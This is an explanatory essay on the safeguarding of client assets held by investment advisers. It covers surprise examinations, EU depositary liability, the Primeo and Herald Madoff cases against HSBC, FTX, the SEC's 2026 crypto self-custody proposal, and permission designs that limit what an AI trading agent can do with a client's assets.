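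SEC staff told GAO that, since the amendments took effect in March 2010, accountants had found material breaches of the rule at around 100 advisers. That is about 8 percent of the number under examination in 2013, though the same advisers were not necessarily examined every year. GAO's example is a failure to keep client securities with a qualified custodian, which may be a sign of theft or a mistake. GAO does not report how many of the 100 advisers had stolen anything, or how much money clients recovered as a result. The SEC also uses the accountants' findings to decide which advisers its own staff should visit, so a breach that looks minor could lead the SEC to discover a theft.

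The SEC's own examiners found problems much more often. According to GAO's summary, a March 2013 SEC staff alert on custody reported deficiencies in about 33 percent of recent examinations, or more than 140. The consequences ranged from immediate correction by the adviser to referral for enforcement and litigation.

When the SEC announced the alert, it explained that some of these advisers did not realise that acting as trustees, signing cheques for clients or paying clients' bills gave them custody and brought them under the rule. Others had not met the requirements for surprise examinations, or had mixed clients' assets with their own or their employees' in a single account. Some advisers to funds could not show that they had sent the audited accounts to every investor.

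The SEC doesn't choose advisers at random, and its staff counted deficiencies that an accountant might not consider material, so these two figures don't show that accountants miss three-quarters of the problems. But the alert does point to a gap that better accounting cannot close. An adviser that doesn't know it has custody won't hire an accountant, and neither will one that knows and intends to steal. SEC staff told GAO that a dishonest adviser might not register, might not report that it had custody, or might never arrange the examination.

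### Detection and deterrence

A surprise examination can detect a theft that has already happened, or deter an adviser who fears being caught from stealing. The SEC claimed both benefits in 2009, arguing that advisers would behave better if they knew someone could verify the assets at any time, and that clients would lose less if accountants discovered thefts earlier.

The rule requires one surprise examination in each calendar year, so an adviser examined in March can expect no other before January. The gap can be nearly two years if one examination falls in January and the next in December of the following year. But an adviser who steals during the gap still has to explain the missing money when the accountant returns. Putting it back beforehand may not hide the theft, because the accountant also looks at withdrawals since the last visit and asks clients about them.

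Many of the regulators and industry representatives whom GAO interviewed agreed that surprise examinations can deter fraud. This opinion is reasonable, and some who held it represented advisers who would have preferred not to pay for the examinations, but it is still only an opinion. The SEC acknowledged that the benefits were "difficult to quantify", and none of the comment letters supplied data on them.

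*Predicting Fraud by Investment Managers* (2012), by Stephen Dimmock and William Gerken, tested whether the information that advisers disclose to the SEC could predict fraud. Past legal and regulatory violations, conflicts of interest and disclosures about monitoring all helped predict it. An investor who avoided the 5 percent of firms with the highest predicted risk would have avoided 29 percent of the fraud cases and more than 40 percent of the money lost. This is a good argument for sending examiners to the riskiest firms first. But it doesn't show what would have happened if an accountant had examined those firms, because a characteristic can predict fraud without causing it.

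None of these works isolates the effect of surprise examinations on theft. The SEC predicted the effect, GAO measured costs and collected opinions, and Dimmock and Gerken studied the warning signs. The claim that examinations reduce theft therefore rests mainly on reasoning about how they work.

Dating each theft from when it began would show the effect of surprise examinations better than counting enforcement cases before and after 2010. The number of known cases goes up if examinations detect more thefts and down if they deter thieves, so examinations that did both equally well might seem to have no effect. If examinations deter theft, fewer thefts should begin at the advisers that became subject to them in 2010 than at similar advisers that remained exempt. If they improve detection, the thefts that do occur should end sooner.

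Without such a study, we can still compare the cost of the examinations with the amount stolen. On the SEC's estimates, they cost about $60 million a year, nearly twice the $31.7 million allegedly stolen in the four cases from 2009. Those were only the thefts that the SEC had recently discovered at independent custodians, so the yearly total was probably higher. Even so, the examinations would have to prevent or cut short a good deal of theft to save clients as much as advisers spend on them.

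## Should the custodian have to be a separate firm?

In 2009 the SEC considered a blunter measure than examinations and control reports: forbidding advisers to hold their clients' assets or leave them with an affiliate. It decided against the ban. The European Union does require investment funds to use a separate firm, called a depositary, to hold their assets and oversee the manager.

The EU approach gives a fund's investors better protection, mainly because the depositary usually has to replace securities that go missing. But a separate custodian is little use if it has no evidence of its own that the assets exist. Some funds that invested with Madoff had an unrelated bank as custodian, and the bank left the assets with Madoff's firm.

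### Why the SEC only recommended it

The main argument for banning affiliated custodians is that they are easier to corrupt. If one person owns both the adviser and the custodian, that person can tell the custodian's staff to transfer a client's money. Even an American Bar Association committee that opposed a ban agreed, as the SEC noted, that an adviser might "misappropriate assets as a result of collusion with [its] affiliated custodians".

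Supporters of a ban included the North American Securities Administrators Association, which represents state regulators. Opponents included brokerages such as Schwab and E*Trade, which had an interest in keeping their clients' accounts. Several opponents argued that a ban would hurt small investors, and the SEC took this argument seriously.

Many small investors have wrap accounts, in which one firm or group provides both advice and brokerage for a single fee. A client with $20,000 in a wrap account might pay 1 percent a year, or $200. If the firm had to pay an outside custodian $50 a year, it would lose a quarter of its income from this client. The same charge would barely affect an institution with $20 million, and institutions commonly use an unaffiliated bank already. The SEC was concerned that requiring a separate custodian could make many of the small accounts unavailable, so it only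 encouraged independent custodians as "a best practice whenever feasible".

The SEC did not estimate how many accounts firms would close. The risk to small investors was real, but its size was uncertain because some firms would probably have raised their fees or found a cheap custodian instead.

Schwab also suggested that every qualified custodian, whether or not related to the adviser, should have to obtain an internal control report, but the SEC did not adopt this.

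### What a European depositary does

Two EU directives, which member states must write into their national laws, set out the depositary's duties. *Directive 2011/61/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) covers alternative funds, such as hedge funds. *Directive 2014/91/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) covers retail funds, which sell to the general public. Retail funds already had depositaries before 2014, but national laws differed on what a depositary had to do and when it was liable.

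Each fund must have a single depositary, which cannot be the fund's manager. The depositary holds the fund's shares and bonds in accounts on its own books, separate from its own property. For assets it can't hold this way, such as buildings, the depositary must verify that the fund owns them. It may base this check on documents from the manager and, "where available", outside evidence, so investors have weaker protection for these assets.

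The depositary also monitors the fund's cash. It must check that investors' payments have arrived and that the money is in an account opened for the fund. When the fund sells an asset, the depositary must make sure the payment arrives within the usual time. These duties would have made Madoff's fraud harder, because he needed his clients' money to go into his own firm's bank account and stay there.

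Finally, the depositary oversees the manager. It must make sure the manager values the fund according to the law and the fund's own rules, and it must refuse instructions that break them. For example, if the rules allow the fund to put at most 10 percent of its money in one company, and the manager orders a purchase that would take it to 30 percent, the depositary should refuse. The US custody rule does not give custodians this job.

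The European directives stop one company from being both manager and depositary, but they don't stop one banking group from owning both. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/438* (2016) deals with some of the resulting conflicts in articles on common management and the independence of boards. A hedge fund's prime broker, a firm that typically lends to the fund and trades with it, can also be its depositary if it keeps the two jobs apart internally. This resembles the SEC's exception for related firms that are operationally independent.

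### The duty to replace lost securities

If a depositary loses securities it is holding, it must return securities of the same type, or their value in money, without undue delay. Suppose an employee of the depositary secretly sells 10,000 shares that belong to a fund, worth €50 each, and keeps the proceeds. The depositary owes the fund 10,000 shares or €500,000, and the fund does not have to prove that the depositary was careless.

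The depositary can escape this duty only by proving that an external event beyond its reasonable control caused the loss, and that no reasonable effort could have avoided the consequences. According to the 2014 directive, fraud by an employee is not an external event. The detailed rules for retail funds, in Better Regulation's *Article 19 Liability discharge* (2016), also rule out this defence if the loss resulted from the actions of a firm holding the securities for the depositary.

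The duty to replace covers securities but not cash. For missing cash and other losses, the depositary has to pay only if it was negligent or deliberately failed in its duties.

A depositary can delegate safekeeping, for example to a local bank in a distant market, but it must monitor cash and oversee the manager itself. It needs an objective reason to delegate, and it must choose the other firm carefully and keep checking on it. That firm must keep the assets separate from its own and have periodic outside audits to confirm that it has the securities.

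The rules for alternative funds published by Better Regulation (2020) also require the depositary to reconcile its records with the other firm's as often as necessary. A later amendment, described in a Council of the EU document, requires the depositary to keep its own record of which delegated assets belong to which fund.

Delegation does not normally reduce the depositary's liability. The 2011 directive allows an exception for alternative funds if there is an objective reason, the fund agrees and a contract transfers the liability to the other firm. Investors could then be left with a claim against an insolvent sub-custodian and none against the depositary. The 2014 directive, which covers retail funds, has no such exception and makes any agreement that limits the depositary's liability void. It also extends the ban on being both manager and depositary to firms that hold assets for the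 depositary, which should stop a depositary from handing a fund's assets back to its manager.

### The bank that relied on Madoff's records

Primeo was a Cayman Islands fund that gave Bank Austria's customers access to foreign investments. Its custodian was HSBC Securities Services (Luxembourg), which joined the HSBC group in 2004. A sister company, Bank of Bermuda (Cayman), was the fund's administrator, responsible for calculating the fund's value and keeping its books. It delegated most of this work to the custodian, so in practice the same company did both jobs.

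Primeo also opened accounts with Madoff's firm, which acted as its investment manager, broker and custodian. The Privy Council's *Primeo Fund (in Official Liquidation) v Bank of Bermuda (Cayman) Ltd* (2023), a judgment from the Cayman Islands' final court of appeal, describes how the Luxembourg company signed an agreement in August 2002 that made Madoff's firm its sub-custodian. Formally, an independent custodian was now responsible for Primeo's assets, but that custodian still got its information about them from Madoff.

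The administrator tried to verify the assets by comparing two sets of information, but both came from Madoff's firm, as in the SEC's 1992 examination. The trial judge found that a reasonably competent administrator could not have satisfied itself in this way.

Primeo also had an auditor, Ernst & Young. But the custodian's confirmations of the assets were based entirely on Madoff's data, and the administrator had been reassured by the auditor's clean opinions. The custodian, administrator and auditor all seemed to agree that the assets existed, although their information came from one source. The judge found that by May 2005 the administrator knew that the confirmations contained nothing independent, and that Ernst & Young was no longer willing to rely on the work of Madoff's auditor. He held that the administrator was grossly negligent from then on.

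### What the courts decided about HSBC

Primeo claimed about $2 billion from the two companies, according to Mondaq's *Privy Council dismisses Primeo's final appeal in US$2bn Madoff litigation*. The Privy Council held the custodian liable for Madoff's thefts from August 2002 to May 2007, whether or not it was at fault, because Madoff's firm was its sub-custodian. Primeo still received no damages.

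Primeo calculated its loss from the cash it had paid to Madoff's firm in those years, but the firm had paid back more than that over the same period, so on this calculation Primeo had lost nothing. Primeo also tried to claim for the balance it supposedly had when the custodian took responsibility, but the Privy Council ruled that it had raised this argument too late. Primeo's lawyers at Mourant point out in *The principle of finality and the correct approaches to contributory negligence* that the fund had established every element of the custodian's liability.

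The Privy Council also agreed that the administrator had been negligent, and grossly negligent from 2005. But the trial judge was not persuaded that Primeo would have withdrawn its money if the administrator had done its job, and the Privy Council would not let Primeo argue for the first time on appeal that it had lost a chance to withdraw. Primeo was also too late to bring claims based on the companies' own fault before 20 February 2007. The court found that Primeo could not show that either company had deliberately broken its duties.

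Herald, another fund that invested with Madoff and used the same custodian, sued in Luxembourg in April 2009. A court there dismissed its claim for the return of securities in 2013, and both sides appealed. In October 2025 Luxembourg's Court of Cassation rejected HSBC's appeal over the securities but accepted its appeal on a separate claim for cash (Claims Journal, 2025). HSBC said it would set aside $1.1 billion, which is a provision for a possible payment, not a settlement or an award. According to Alliance News, HSBC planned a second appeal and would contest the amount if it lost.

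Herald has also alleged that HSBC failed in its duties as custodian, and at one point claimed $5.6 billion. Alpha Prime, a third fund, has made similar allegations. Neither fund had proved its allegations in court when the Privy Council gave its judgment in November 2023. Herald and Primeo's settlement with Madoff's trustee did not involve HSBC, so it is not evidence against the bank.

### What makes a custodian independent

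Separate ownership makes collusion harder because the adviser cannot give orders to the custodian's staff. Primeo's custodian shared no owner with Madoff, but this did not help because the custodian left the assets with him.

Separate records matter more than a separate firm. A custodian's record is useful if it comes from transactions the custodian carried out itself, or from a source the manager doesn't control. Even if the SEC had accepted Schwab's suggestion and required a control report from every custodian, the report would not necessarily have revealed the problem at Primeo's custodian, HSBC. Madoff's firm was unaffiliated with HSBC, so an accountant might have compared the two firms' records and found that they matched. The accountant also needs to ask whether the manager controls any firm in the chain of custody.

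The US rule relies more than the EU's on direct contact with the client, mainly through the custodian's quarterly statements. A European retail fund's depositary must regularly send a full list of the assets to the fund company or its manager, but the directive does not require it to send the list to each investor. This is reasonable for a fund with thousands of investors, few of whom could check a long list of holdings, but it makes investors more dependent on the depositary doing its job.

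Liability for loss gives the custodian a reason to verify the assets, but this is not always enough. Primeo's custodian was liable for Madoff's thefts under its contract and still did not verify them. However, it later argued that it had never owed Primeo any duties for the investments with Madoff, and the courts took years to decide that it had. A bank is more likely to take precautions if the law, like the 2014 directive, makes its liability clear from the start and does not let it contract out of that liability.

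### The costs of a separate custodian

A bank that must replace lost securities will charge for that risk, and a small bank may be unable to take it at all. Bloomberg Law's *HSBC Takes $1.1 Billion Hit on Madoff Fraud Litigation* (2025) reported that the $1.1 billion provision would lower HSBC's core capital ratio, a measure of its ability to absorb losses, by around 0.15 percentage points. At a bank one-hundredth of the size, the same provision would lower the ratio by about 15 percentage points, which few banks could survive. Strict liability therefore probably favours the largest custodians and concentrates assets in them.

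If a large custodian fails, its clients need not lose their securities, because EU law keeps a fund's securities out of reach of the depositary's creditors. But if securities are missing, the custodian must replace them, and it can do so only as far as its own finances allow. Suppose a custodian holds €100 billion for its clients and has €500 million of its own. If 1 percent of the clients' assets are missing, it owes €1 billion and can pay at most half. The 2014 directive invited the European Commission to study when a depositary's failure could leave investors with losses they could not recover.

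Concentration also exposes custodians to political disputes. Euroclear, a Belgian firm that holds securities for other institutions, has blocked Russian central bank assets under EU sanctions. The Brussels Times' *Russian court rejects Euroclear appeal over frozen assets* (2026) reports that a Russian court ordered Euroclear in May 2026 to pay more than €200 billion in compensation. The firm does not accept the court's jurisdiction and said the judgment had not affected its business or finances, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Eingefrorene Reserven*. But a ban on adviser self-custody would not create this kind of concentration, because a brokerage that holds its own clients' shares already depends on a central depository such as DTC.

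For investment funds, the benefits of a separate custodian probably outweigh these costs, since a fund can spread the depositary's fee over all its investors. The case is weaker for a $20,000 wrap account, so the SEC's decision to rely on outside checks there is easier to defend.

A requirement for a separate custodian also cannot work if no suitable firm will hold the asset. Some countries require certain securities to be held by a local firm. If no local firm meets the usual regulatory standards, the EU directives let a depositary use one that doesn't, provided investors know in advance. In October 2026 the SEC proposed letting advisers hold crypto assets themselves, but only if no qualified custodian would take them, according to A&O Shearman's *SEC Proposes Crypto Asset Custody Framework For Investment Advisers And Regulated Funds* (2026).

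## When may an adviser hold crypto assets itself?

Crypto assets are entries on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Banks and brokers have been slow to hold them for clients, but the custody rule still generally requires an adviser with custody of a client's crypto securities to keep them with a qualified custodian. If none will take them, the adviser's only lawful choice may be not to buy them.

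On 1 October 2026 the SEC proposed letting advisers hold crypto assets themselves, under strict conditions, for as long as no qualified custodian will hold them. As of mid-November, the proposal was open for comment until 7 December 2026. Gesmer Updegrove's *The SEC Wants To Make Crypto Custody Easier* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't yet allow firms to change their custody arrangements.

### What a private key can do

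Each holding on a blockchain sits at an address. Anyone who knows the address can send assets there, but moving assets out requires a signature made with the private key, a secret number. The network checks that the signature is valid, but not who made it or why. An employee who copies the key can use it from anywhere, and the firm won't notice anything missing until the assets are gone.

With shares, a custodian can carry out an adviser's order to sell but refuse to wire the proceeds to the adviser's own bank account. An adviser that holds the private key to a client's crypto assets, however, can normally either exchange the tokens for others or send them to its own address, and the network will accept both kinds of transfer. An adviser that needs the key to trade can therefore also steal the tokens, unless someone has programmed limits into the account.

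Thefts and mistaken transfers are also hard to undo. A bank can sometimes recall a wire, but most blockchains have no operator who can reverse a transfer, although the issuers of some tokens can freeze them. A client who spots a strange withdrawal on a quarterly statement may therefore be weeks too late. Precautions before a transfer matter more for crypto than for shares, and checks afterwards are less useful.

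Losing a private key can be as bad as having it stolen. Unlike a share certificate, which the company can replace, a lost key is gone permanently, and without it nobody can move the assets. Keeping copies reduces the risk of loss but gives thieves more opportunities to steal the key.

An adviser who wants a newly launched crypto asset may find no qualified custodian for it. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, said that custody services can lag a crypto asset's launch by many months, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *SEC proposes crypto custody rules for investment advisers*.

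### What a public ledger proves

On a public blockchain, anyone can look up an address and see what it holds and every transfer in or out. Madoff's clients had no comparable way to check his firm's holdings, because DTC did not deal with them. If his firm had claimed to hold tokens at a given address, a client could have checked within a few minutes whether they were there. Backdating trades would also have been harder, because the ledger records when each transfer happened.

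But the ledger doesn't show who is entitled to the assets. Suppose an address holds 1,000 tokens, and an adviser owes 1,000 tokens to each of ten clients. The adviser can give all ten clients the same address. Each will see the right balance, but the adviser will be 9,000 tokens short. The adviser could also have promised the 1,000 tokens to a lender, and the ledger might not show that either.

A dishonest adviser could claim to control an address that belongs to a wealthy stranger. The client can rule this out by asking the adviser to sign a message with the address's private key. The signature proves that the adviser has the key, but not that nobody else has a copy. *Webform Comments from Anonymous* (2023), a letter to the SEC, quotes the agency's admission that "proving exclusive control of a crypto asset may be more challenging" than for shares and bonds.

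### FTX and its trading firm

FTX was a crypto exchange that held its customers' money and tokens. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also controlled Alameda Research, a trading firm that took billions of dollars of FTX customers' deposits and spent them on its own trading, investments and debts. In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw, FTX could not pay them, and it filed for bankruptcy. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. The judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison and put the customers' losses at $8 billion.

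At FTX, as at Madoff's firm, the people who could use the assets also controlled the record of what customers were owed. Outsiders could use the public ledger to see tokens at addresses they believed to be FTX's, but customers' balances existed only in FTX's own database, so nobody outside could compare what FTX had with what it owed.

The custody rule did not apply to FTX, which was not an investment adviser, but it did apply to advisers who left clients' crypto securities there. *SEC Custody Rule Creates Crypto Compliance Conundrum* (Browder, Littman and Passalacqua, 2024) describes the SEC's case against one of them, Galois, which allegedly failed to keep certain crypto securities with a qualified custodian. Galois's fund held assets on trading platforms including FTX and lost about half its assets when FTX collapsed.

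Both sides of the later argument can cite this case. A qualified custodian should have kept the fund's assets separate from its own, and FTX did not. But the fund would also have avoided the loss if Galois had kept the keys itself and been honest and careful. Giving the assets to another firm helps only if that firm is safer than the adviser.

### The proposal of 2023 and its withdrawal

In February 2023, three months after FTX's bankruptcy, the SEC proposed to extend the custody rule from funds and securities to nearly all client assets. According to JD Supra, the agency may have had in mind the bankrupt crypto companies that had mixed customers' assets with their own. Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Proposes Custody Rule Overhaul* explains that advisers would have had to move private keys in their custody to a qualified custodian. The SEC acknowledged that custodians might not be able to hold the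 keys.

According to Chapman's *SEC Proposes Expanded Custody Rule* (2023), virtually no qualified custodian accepted crypto assets beyond a few widely traded ones. Advisers with other tokens often left them on exchanges or kept the keys themselves. The SEC's proposal would have banned both practices without providing a lawful alternative for tokens that no custodian would accept.

SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce voted against the proposal. She thought it might reduce the number of qualified crypto custodians and leave investors more exposed to theft, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *SEC Proposes Significant Changes to Investment Adviser Custody Rule*. Katten's *SEC Proposes Amendments to the Custody Rule* quotes her warning that investors might have to remove assets from a firm that had "developed safeguarding procedures" for them.

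Five crypto investment firms also argued in a letter to the SEC that, without a self-custody option, investors would miss opportunities and advisers would have to neglect their duty to clients (Blockworks, *Bain Capital Crypto Among 5 Firms Bashing SEC's Proposed Custody Rule*). The firms had an obvious interest in being able to buy more tokens, but they were right about assets without a custodian, and the SEC had already partly conceded the point. The anonymous letter argued instead for rigorous and continuing oversight of crypto custodians, because checking a custodian only at the start would miss later failures.

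In March 2025 Mark Uyeda, then the SEC's acting chairman, said there might be "significant challenges" in going ahead with the proposed custody rule and asked staff to look for alternatives, according to Blockhead's *SEC acting chair signals potential rollback of proposed crypto custody rule* (2025). He had voted to issue the proposal two years earlier, though with reservations. The SEC withdrew it in June 2025. According to Bressler's *Custody Rule or Perhaps the Safeguarding Rule Is Back*, many commenters had agreed with its aims, but most thought it too broad.

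The SEC had helped cause the shortage of custodians. In 2022 its staff issued accounting guidance that made listed banks record customers' crypto as a liability on their own balance sheets. The Digital Chamber (2025), a crypto trade group, told the SEC that, as a result, many banks that already acted as qualified custodians for other assets could not offer crypto custody. The SEC rescinded the guidance in January 2025. By then, some advisers had kept their clients out of crypto altogether, and others had invested anyway and faced enforcement actions, according to Legal 500's *SEC Proposes to Modernize Custody Rules, Including as to Crypto Assets* (2026).

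### State trust companies

A state trust company is a firm licensed by a US state to hold and manage other people's assets. These companies became important crypto custodians partly because federal and state regulation deterred brokers and others, according to a letter to the SEC summarised in Vedder Price's *SEC Staff Issues No-Action Relief Allowing State Trust Companies to Custody Crypto*. Advisers were unsure whether they could lawfully use them, because a bank can be a qualified custodian but only some trust companies meet the legal definition of a bank. Each adviser had to work out whether its own trust company did. In April 2025, Uyeda (2025) urged the SEC to consider whether the law was clear enough.

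SEC staff answered in September 2025 with a no-action letter, a statement that they would not recommend enforcement against firms that meet certain conditions. Dechert (2025) explains that the adviser must check a state-chartered trust company before hiring it and every year afterwards, including whether the state has authorised it to hold crypto. Akin Gump's *SEC Allows State-Chartered Trust Companies to Serve as Crypto Custodians* adds that the adviser must review the company's audited accounts and internal control report. The company must also agree to keep clients' crypto separate from its own assets, and not to lend or pledge it without the client's written consent.

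*SEC Gives Crypto Custody Nod To State Trust Companies* (Keely, 2025) reports that some people welcomed the wider choice of custodians, while others called it an erosion of the custody rules. The critics had some reason for concern, since the quality of supervision can vary between states and an adviser's yearly check is a weak substitute for a strict regulator. But a trust company that meets the conditions is still a separate firm with outside accountants, so it offers clients more protection than an unregulated exchange.

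The October 2026 proposal would turn the staff's position into a rule and name state trust companies as qualified custodians. This would probably make self-custody by advisers rarer, because an adviser could not hold an asset itself if a suitable trust company would take it.

### The proposed test for self-custody

The SEC uses "self-custody" to mean an adviser holding its clients' keys, while most crypto investors use it to mean holding their own keys. Peirce would have preferred to call the adviser's version "shelf-custody", and said that regulators should protect investors' right to hold their own assets. Atkins said the proposal would "close a gap" that had left advisers unsure how to hold crypto lawfully.

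Before holding a crypto asset itself, an adviser would have to make a written finding that no qualified custodian will hold it. The adviser would need a reasonable basis for the finding after due inquiry, and would have to repeat the process at least every quarter. Each asset would need its own finding, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Crypto Custody Rules For Investment Advisers And Regulated Funds*.

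Suppose a company issues shares as tokens on a new blockchain in January. An adviser asks the likely custodians to hold the tokens, but they all refuse, so it records their answers and keeps the tokens itself. It asks again in April and gets the same replies. In July a trust company agrees to take the tokens, so the adviser must hand them over as soon as reasonably practicable. A&O Shearman explains that cost is not an acceptable reason to refuse.

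The adviser decides for itself whether a custodian is available. An honest adviser has little reason to get this wrong on purpose, because self-custody takes a lot of work and money, but a dishonest one might ask only the custodians it expects to refuse. The SEC accepts that a qualified custodian carries a lower risk of theft than adviser self-custody, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Self-Custody, Provided It Isn't Yours* (2026), an article by a self-described bitcoin owner that cites the proposal section by section. The exception therefore makes sense only as a stopgap, and the quarterly finding keeps it temporary.

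Gesmer Updegrove notes that a custodian may hold an asset without supporting everything an adviser wants to do with it. The proposed test is whether a custodian will hold the asset, so an adviser probably could not take the keys just because the custodian was inconvenient for a particular strategy.

### Two people for every transfer

Only staff chosen by the adviser could access the keys, and in the SEC's view the adviser must have exclusive possession of them. At least two of these staff, including a manager, would have to authorise each transfer. The SEC took this from an existing rule for investment funds that hold their own securities.

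A firm can build the two-person condition into the keys. In a multi-signature arrangement, three employees might each have one key, with any two keys enough to move the assets. No employee acting alone can then steal the assets or lose them through carelessness. If a single employee has the whole key and a colleague signs an approval form, that employee can move the assets without the form.

Both people work for the adviser, however well the firm arranges the keys. So the condition protects well against a junior employee but poorly against an owner, who can pressure a subordinate or appoint a relative.

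The condition is also written for humans. Two "supervised persons", one of them from management, must authorise transfers, so a program that signs transfers automatically would probably not count as either.

### The outside checks

Each client's crypto would need its own address, so an adviser could not pool clients' tokens. Every quarter, the adviser would send clients a statement listing the address, the blockchain, the amount held and every transaction. In the statement, the adviser would urge clients to compare it with the ledger. This improves on an adviser's statement about shares, because the client can check the balance without trusting the adviser or a custodian.

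An adviser could still defraud clients by giving several of them the same address, because no client sees the others' statements. An accountant who compared all the addresses would notice at once. The adviser would need an internal control report within six months of taking the keys and every year after that, much as the current rule requires of advisers that are their own custodians.

When the adviser holds the keys itself, the accountant has no outside custodian's records to check, and the ledger is the nearest equivalent. The ledger is as hard to forge as DTC's records, but it doesn't show whether a former employee has kept a copy of a key. The accountant has to judge that from how the adviser created and stored the keys. The first report may also come six months too late, since a thief can transfer the assets in minutes, and the transfer is usually final.

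The remaining conditions deal mostly with competence and insolvency. The adviser must document its expertise in protecting each asset and review its cybersecurity at least once a year. It must also agree with the client in writing to treat the asset as a "financial asset" under Article 8 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model commercial law that US states have adopted with variations. The adviser's creditors then generally can't claim the asset if the adviser becomes insolvent.

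That agreement doesn't replace stolen assets. The SEC considers the agreement critical partly because advisers have neither the deposit insurance that covers banks nor the industry fund that covers brokerage customers. If an adviser loses or steals a client's tokens, the client may have only a claim against the adviser, which could be a small firm with little money.

The board of a mutual fund or similar regulated fund would have to review the adviser's finding every quarter and decide each year that the crypto would receive reasonable care. Other clients have no board to make these checks.

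### Whether the client should have a key

Dechert's *Proposed Custody Rules For Investment Advisers And Registered Funds* (2026) explains that holding "any portion" of a key would count as self-custody. An adviser with one key out of three would have to meet all the conditions, even if it could not move the assets alone. The SEC reasoned that losing one part of a key might make the asset permanently inaccessible, and that any part creates some risk of theft.

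Because the adviser must have exclusive possession, it also could not share the keys with the client. The SEC considered letting the client hold a part of the key that would be necessary for every transfer but not sufficient on its own. It acknowledged that this would reduce the risk of theft by the adviser. According to Bureaucracy Times, however, the SEC objected that the client might lose the key or guard it badly, and that a busy trader could miss opportunities while waiting for the client's approval.

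Bureaucracy Times replies that slow trading hurts the adviser's strategy but doesn't affect safety. That is only partly right, since the client also loses money if the adviser can't sell in time. The objection about lost keys is stronger, but it depends on how the keys work. If the client, the adviser and an independent backup firm each had one key, and any two could authorise a transfer, the assets could still be moved after one key was lost. The adviser also couldn't steal them without help from the client or the backup firm.

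The SEC would probably do better to let clients choose to share keys with their adviser. A key held outside the firm offers the most protection against a dishonest owner, and the two-person condition offers the least. Some firms already share keys with clients for security. The proposal would rule this out, and Dechert suggests that these firms comment on it.

### Which assets the proposal covers, and what it would cost

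Under the proposal, the custody rule would still cover only "funds" and "securities" for most clients. Shares in the form of tokens are securities, and certain stablecoins (tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency) count as funds. The SEC generally regards bitcoin and ether as neither, according to A&O Shearman, so an adviser could hold a private client's bitcoin without meeting any of the new conditions, even though it could steal bitcoin as easily as the assets the rule covers. The proposal does cover bitcoin held for mutual funds and other regulated funds.

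The self-custody exception is more useful for new tokens that count as securities than for bitcoin. The rule generally wouldn't cover a hedge fund's bitcoin, and a regulated fund can already find custodians for its bitcoin. The exception is therefore unlikely to help asset managers and hedge funds that want to own bitcoin directly very much, although Crypto Valley Journal expects the proposal to matter mainly to them.

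Perhaps few advisers will find self-custody worth the cost. The SEC estimated that it would cost about $434,000 per adviser per year, according to Bureaucracy Times. An adviser that charges 1 percent a year would need to hold more than $43 million of crypto assets itself to cover that. The SEC estimated that the whole proposal would cost about $4.06 billion over ten years in present value, and that the benefits it could quantify would be about $1.5 million. It said it could not quantify the main benefit, access to crypto for investors who want it through an adviser or fund, so these estimates are a poor guide to whether the proposal is worthwhile.

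### Trading authority and the choice of accountant

The proposal would also change the rule for advisers who never handle crypto. Buying some assets, such as loans, can require payment before the asset arrives, and an adviser who can order such a payment might be able to misdirect it. Lawyers have long argued over whether this power amounts to custody.

The 2023 proposal would have treated discretionary trading authority, the power to trade without asking the client each time, as custody. The new exception for "authorized discretionary trading" takes nearly the opposite approach. According to Shaw (2026), in *SEC seeks to ease advisors' custody burdens with discretionary trading*, it is meant to let advisers trade for clients without triggering onerous custody requirements.

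The National Law Review called the proposal a welcome step, but Dechert warned that its treatment of trading authority could significantly broaden the rule's scope. Basing the exception on whether the adviser can transfer assets is sensible in principle, because that power is the main danger to a client. But the exception probably wouldn't help an adviser who holds a private key, since the key normally lets the adviser send the assets anywhere.

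Proskauer reports that the SEC's plan to drop the PCAOB requirement could lower the cost of audits. The plan might also let advisers hire smaller accounting firms that specialise in crypto and have no public-company clients.

When an adviser holds the assets itself, dropping the requirement brings a saving, but a firm like Madoff's auditor could then qualify more easily. It would be safer to keep the requirement for advisers who hold their clients' keys, or to have someone inspect the actual control reports.

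## What does it mean for an AI agent to hold assets?

An AI agent is a program that takes actions, such as trades or payments, on behalf of a person or firm. It is not a legal person, so it can't own a client's assets or register with the SEC as an adviser. For custody, the main concern is what the agent can do with the assets, particularly whether it can have them sent to someone else.

A program has a private key if it can use a key stored on the computer that runs it. Anyone who controls that computer also has the key. In *Using MCP with Web3*, a Google Cloud guide for developers, Delaroche (2025) notes that most current examples give the agent a private key directly. Most software that connects AI models to crypto wallets requires one.

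An agent can trade or pay with much less power than that. The table lists five arrangements, beginning with the least powerful.

| What the agent can do | Who can move assets out | Who keeps the record | Who can end the agent's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose transactions for a person to sign | The person who signs | The custodian, or the public ledger for crypto | The person, by refusing to sign |
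| Trade in an account it can't withdraw from | The account's owner | The broker or exchange | The owner, the broker or the exchange |
| Ask a signing service for transfers within limits | The agent up to the limits, and the owner | The service and the public ledger | The owner or the service |
| Spend from a separate wallet with a small balance | The agent and the owner | The public ledger | The owner, by cancelling the agent's key |
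| Use the private key to everything | The agent, the owner and anyone with a copy | The public ledger | Nobody, so the owner has to move the assets |

### Agents that propose or only trade

In the design Delaroche considers safest for most users, the agent prepares a transaction but doesn't sign it. A wallet app shows the user what the transaction will do, and nothing happens until the user signs. Delaroche built a demonstration with one of Google's AI models and the MetaMask wallet. He says developers whose software already signs transactions could offer this option by leaving out the last step.

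This protects users only if they read what they sign, and someone who approves fifty requests a day may stop reading them. One signature can give away more than the user expects. On Ethereum, for example, a user can sign a transaction that lets another address later spend any amount of a token the user holds.

With a trading-only account, nobody has to approve each trade. A broker or exchange holds the assets, and the agent logs in with credentials that let it place orders but not withdraw assets. Many crypto exchanges let customers choose these permissions when they connect a program to their account. The agent has roughly the same limited trading authority that a human adviser has at an independent custodian. The arrangement doesn't protect the client from the firm that holds the assets, which could misuse them as FTX did.

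### A service that signs within limits

An agent that pays bills or suppliers must be able to send money, but the owner can keep the private key from it by leaving the key with a separate signing service. The agent requests a transfer, and the service signs it only if it meets the owner's rules, such as a limit of $2,000 a day and a list of ten permitted addresses. An attacker who takes over the agent can then make transfers within those rules but can't copy the key.

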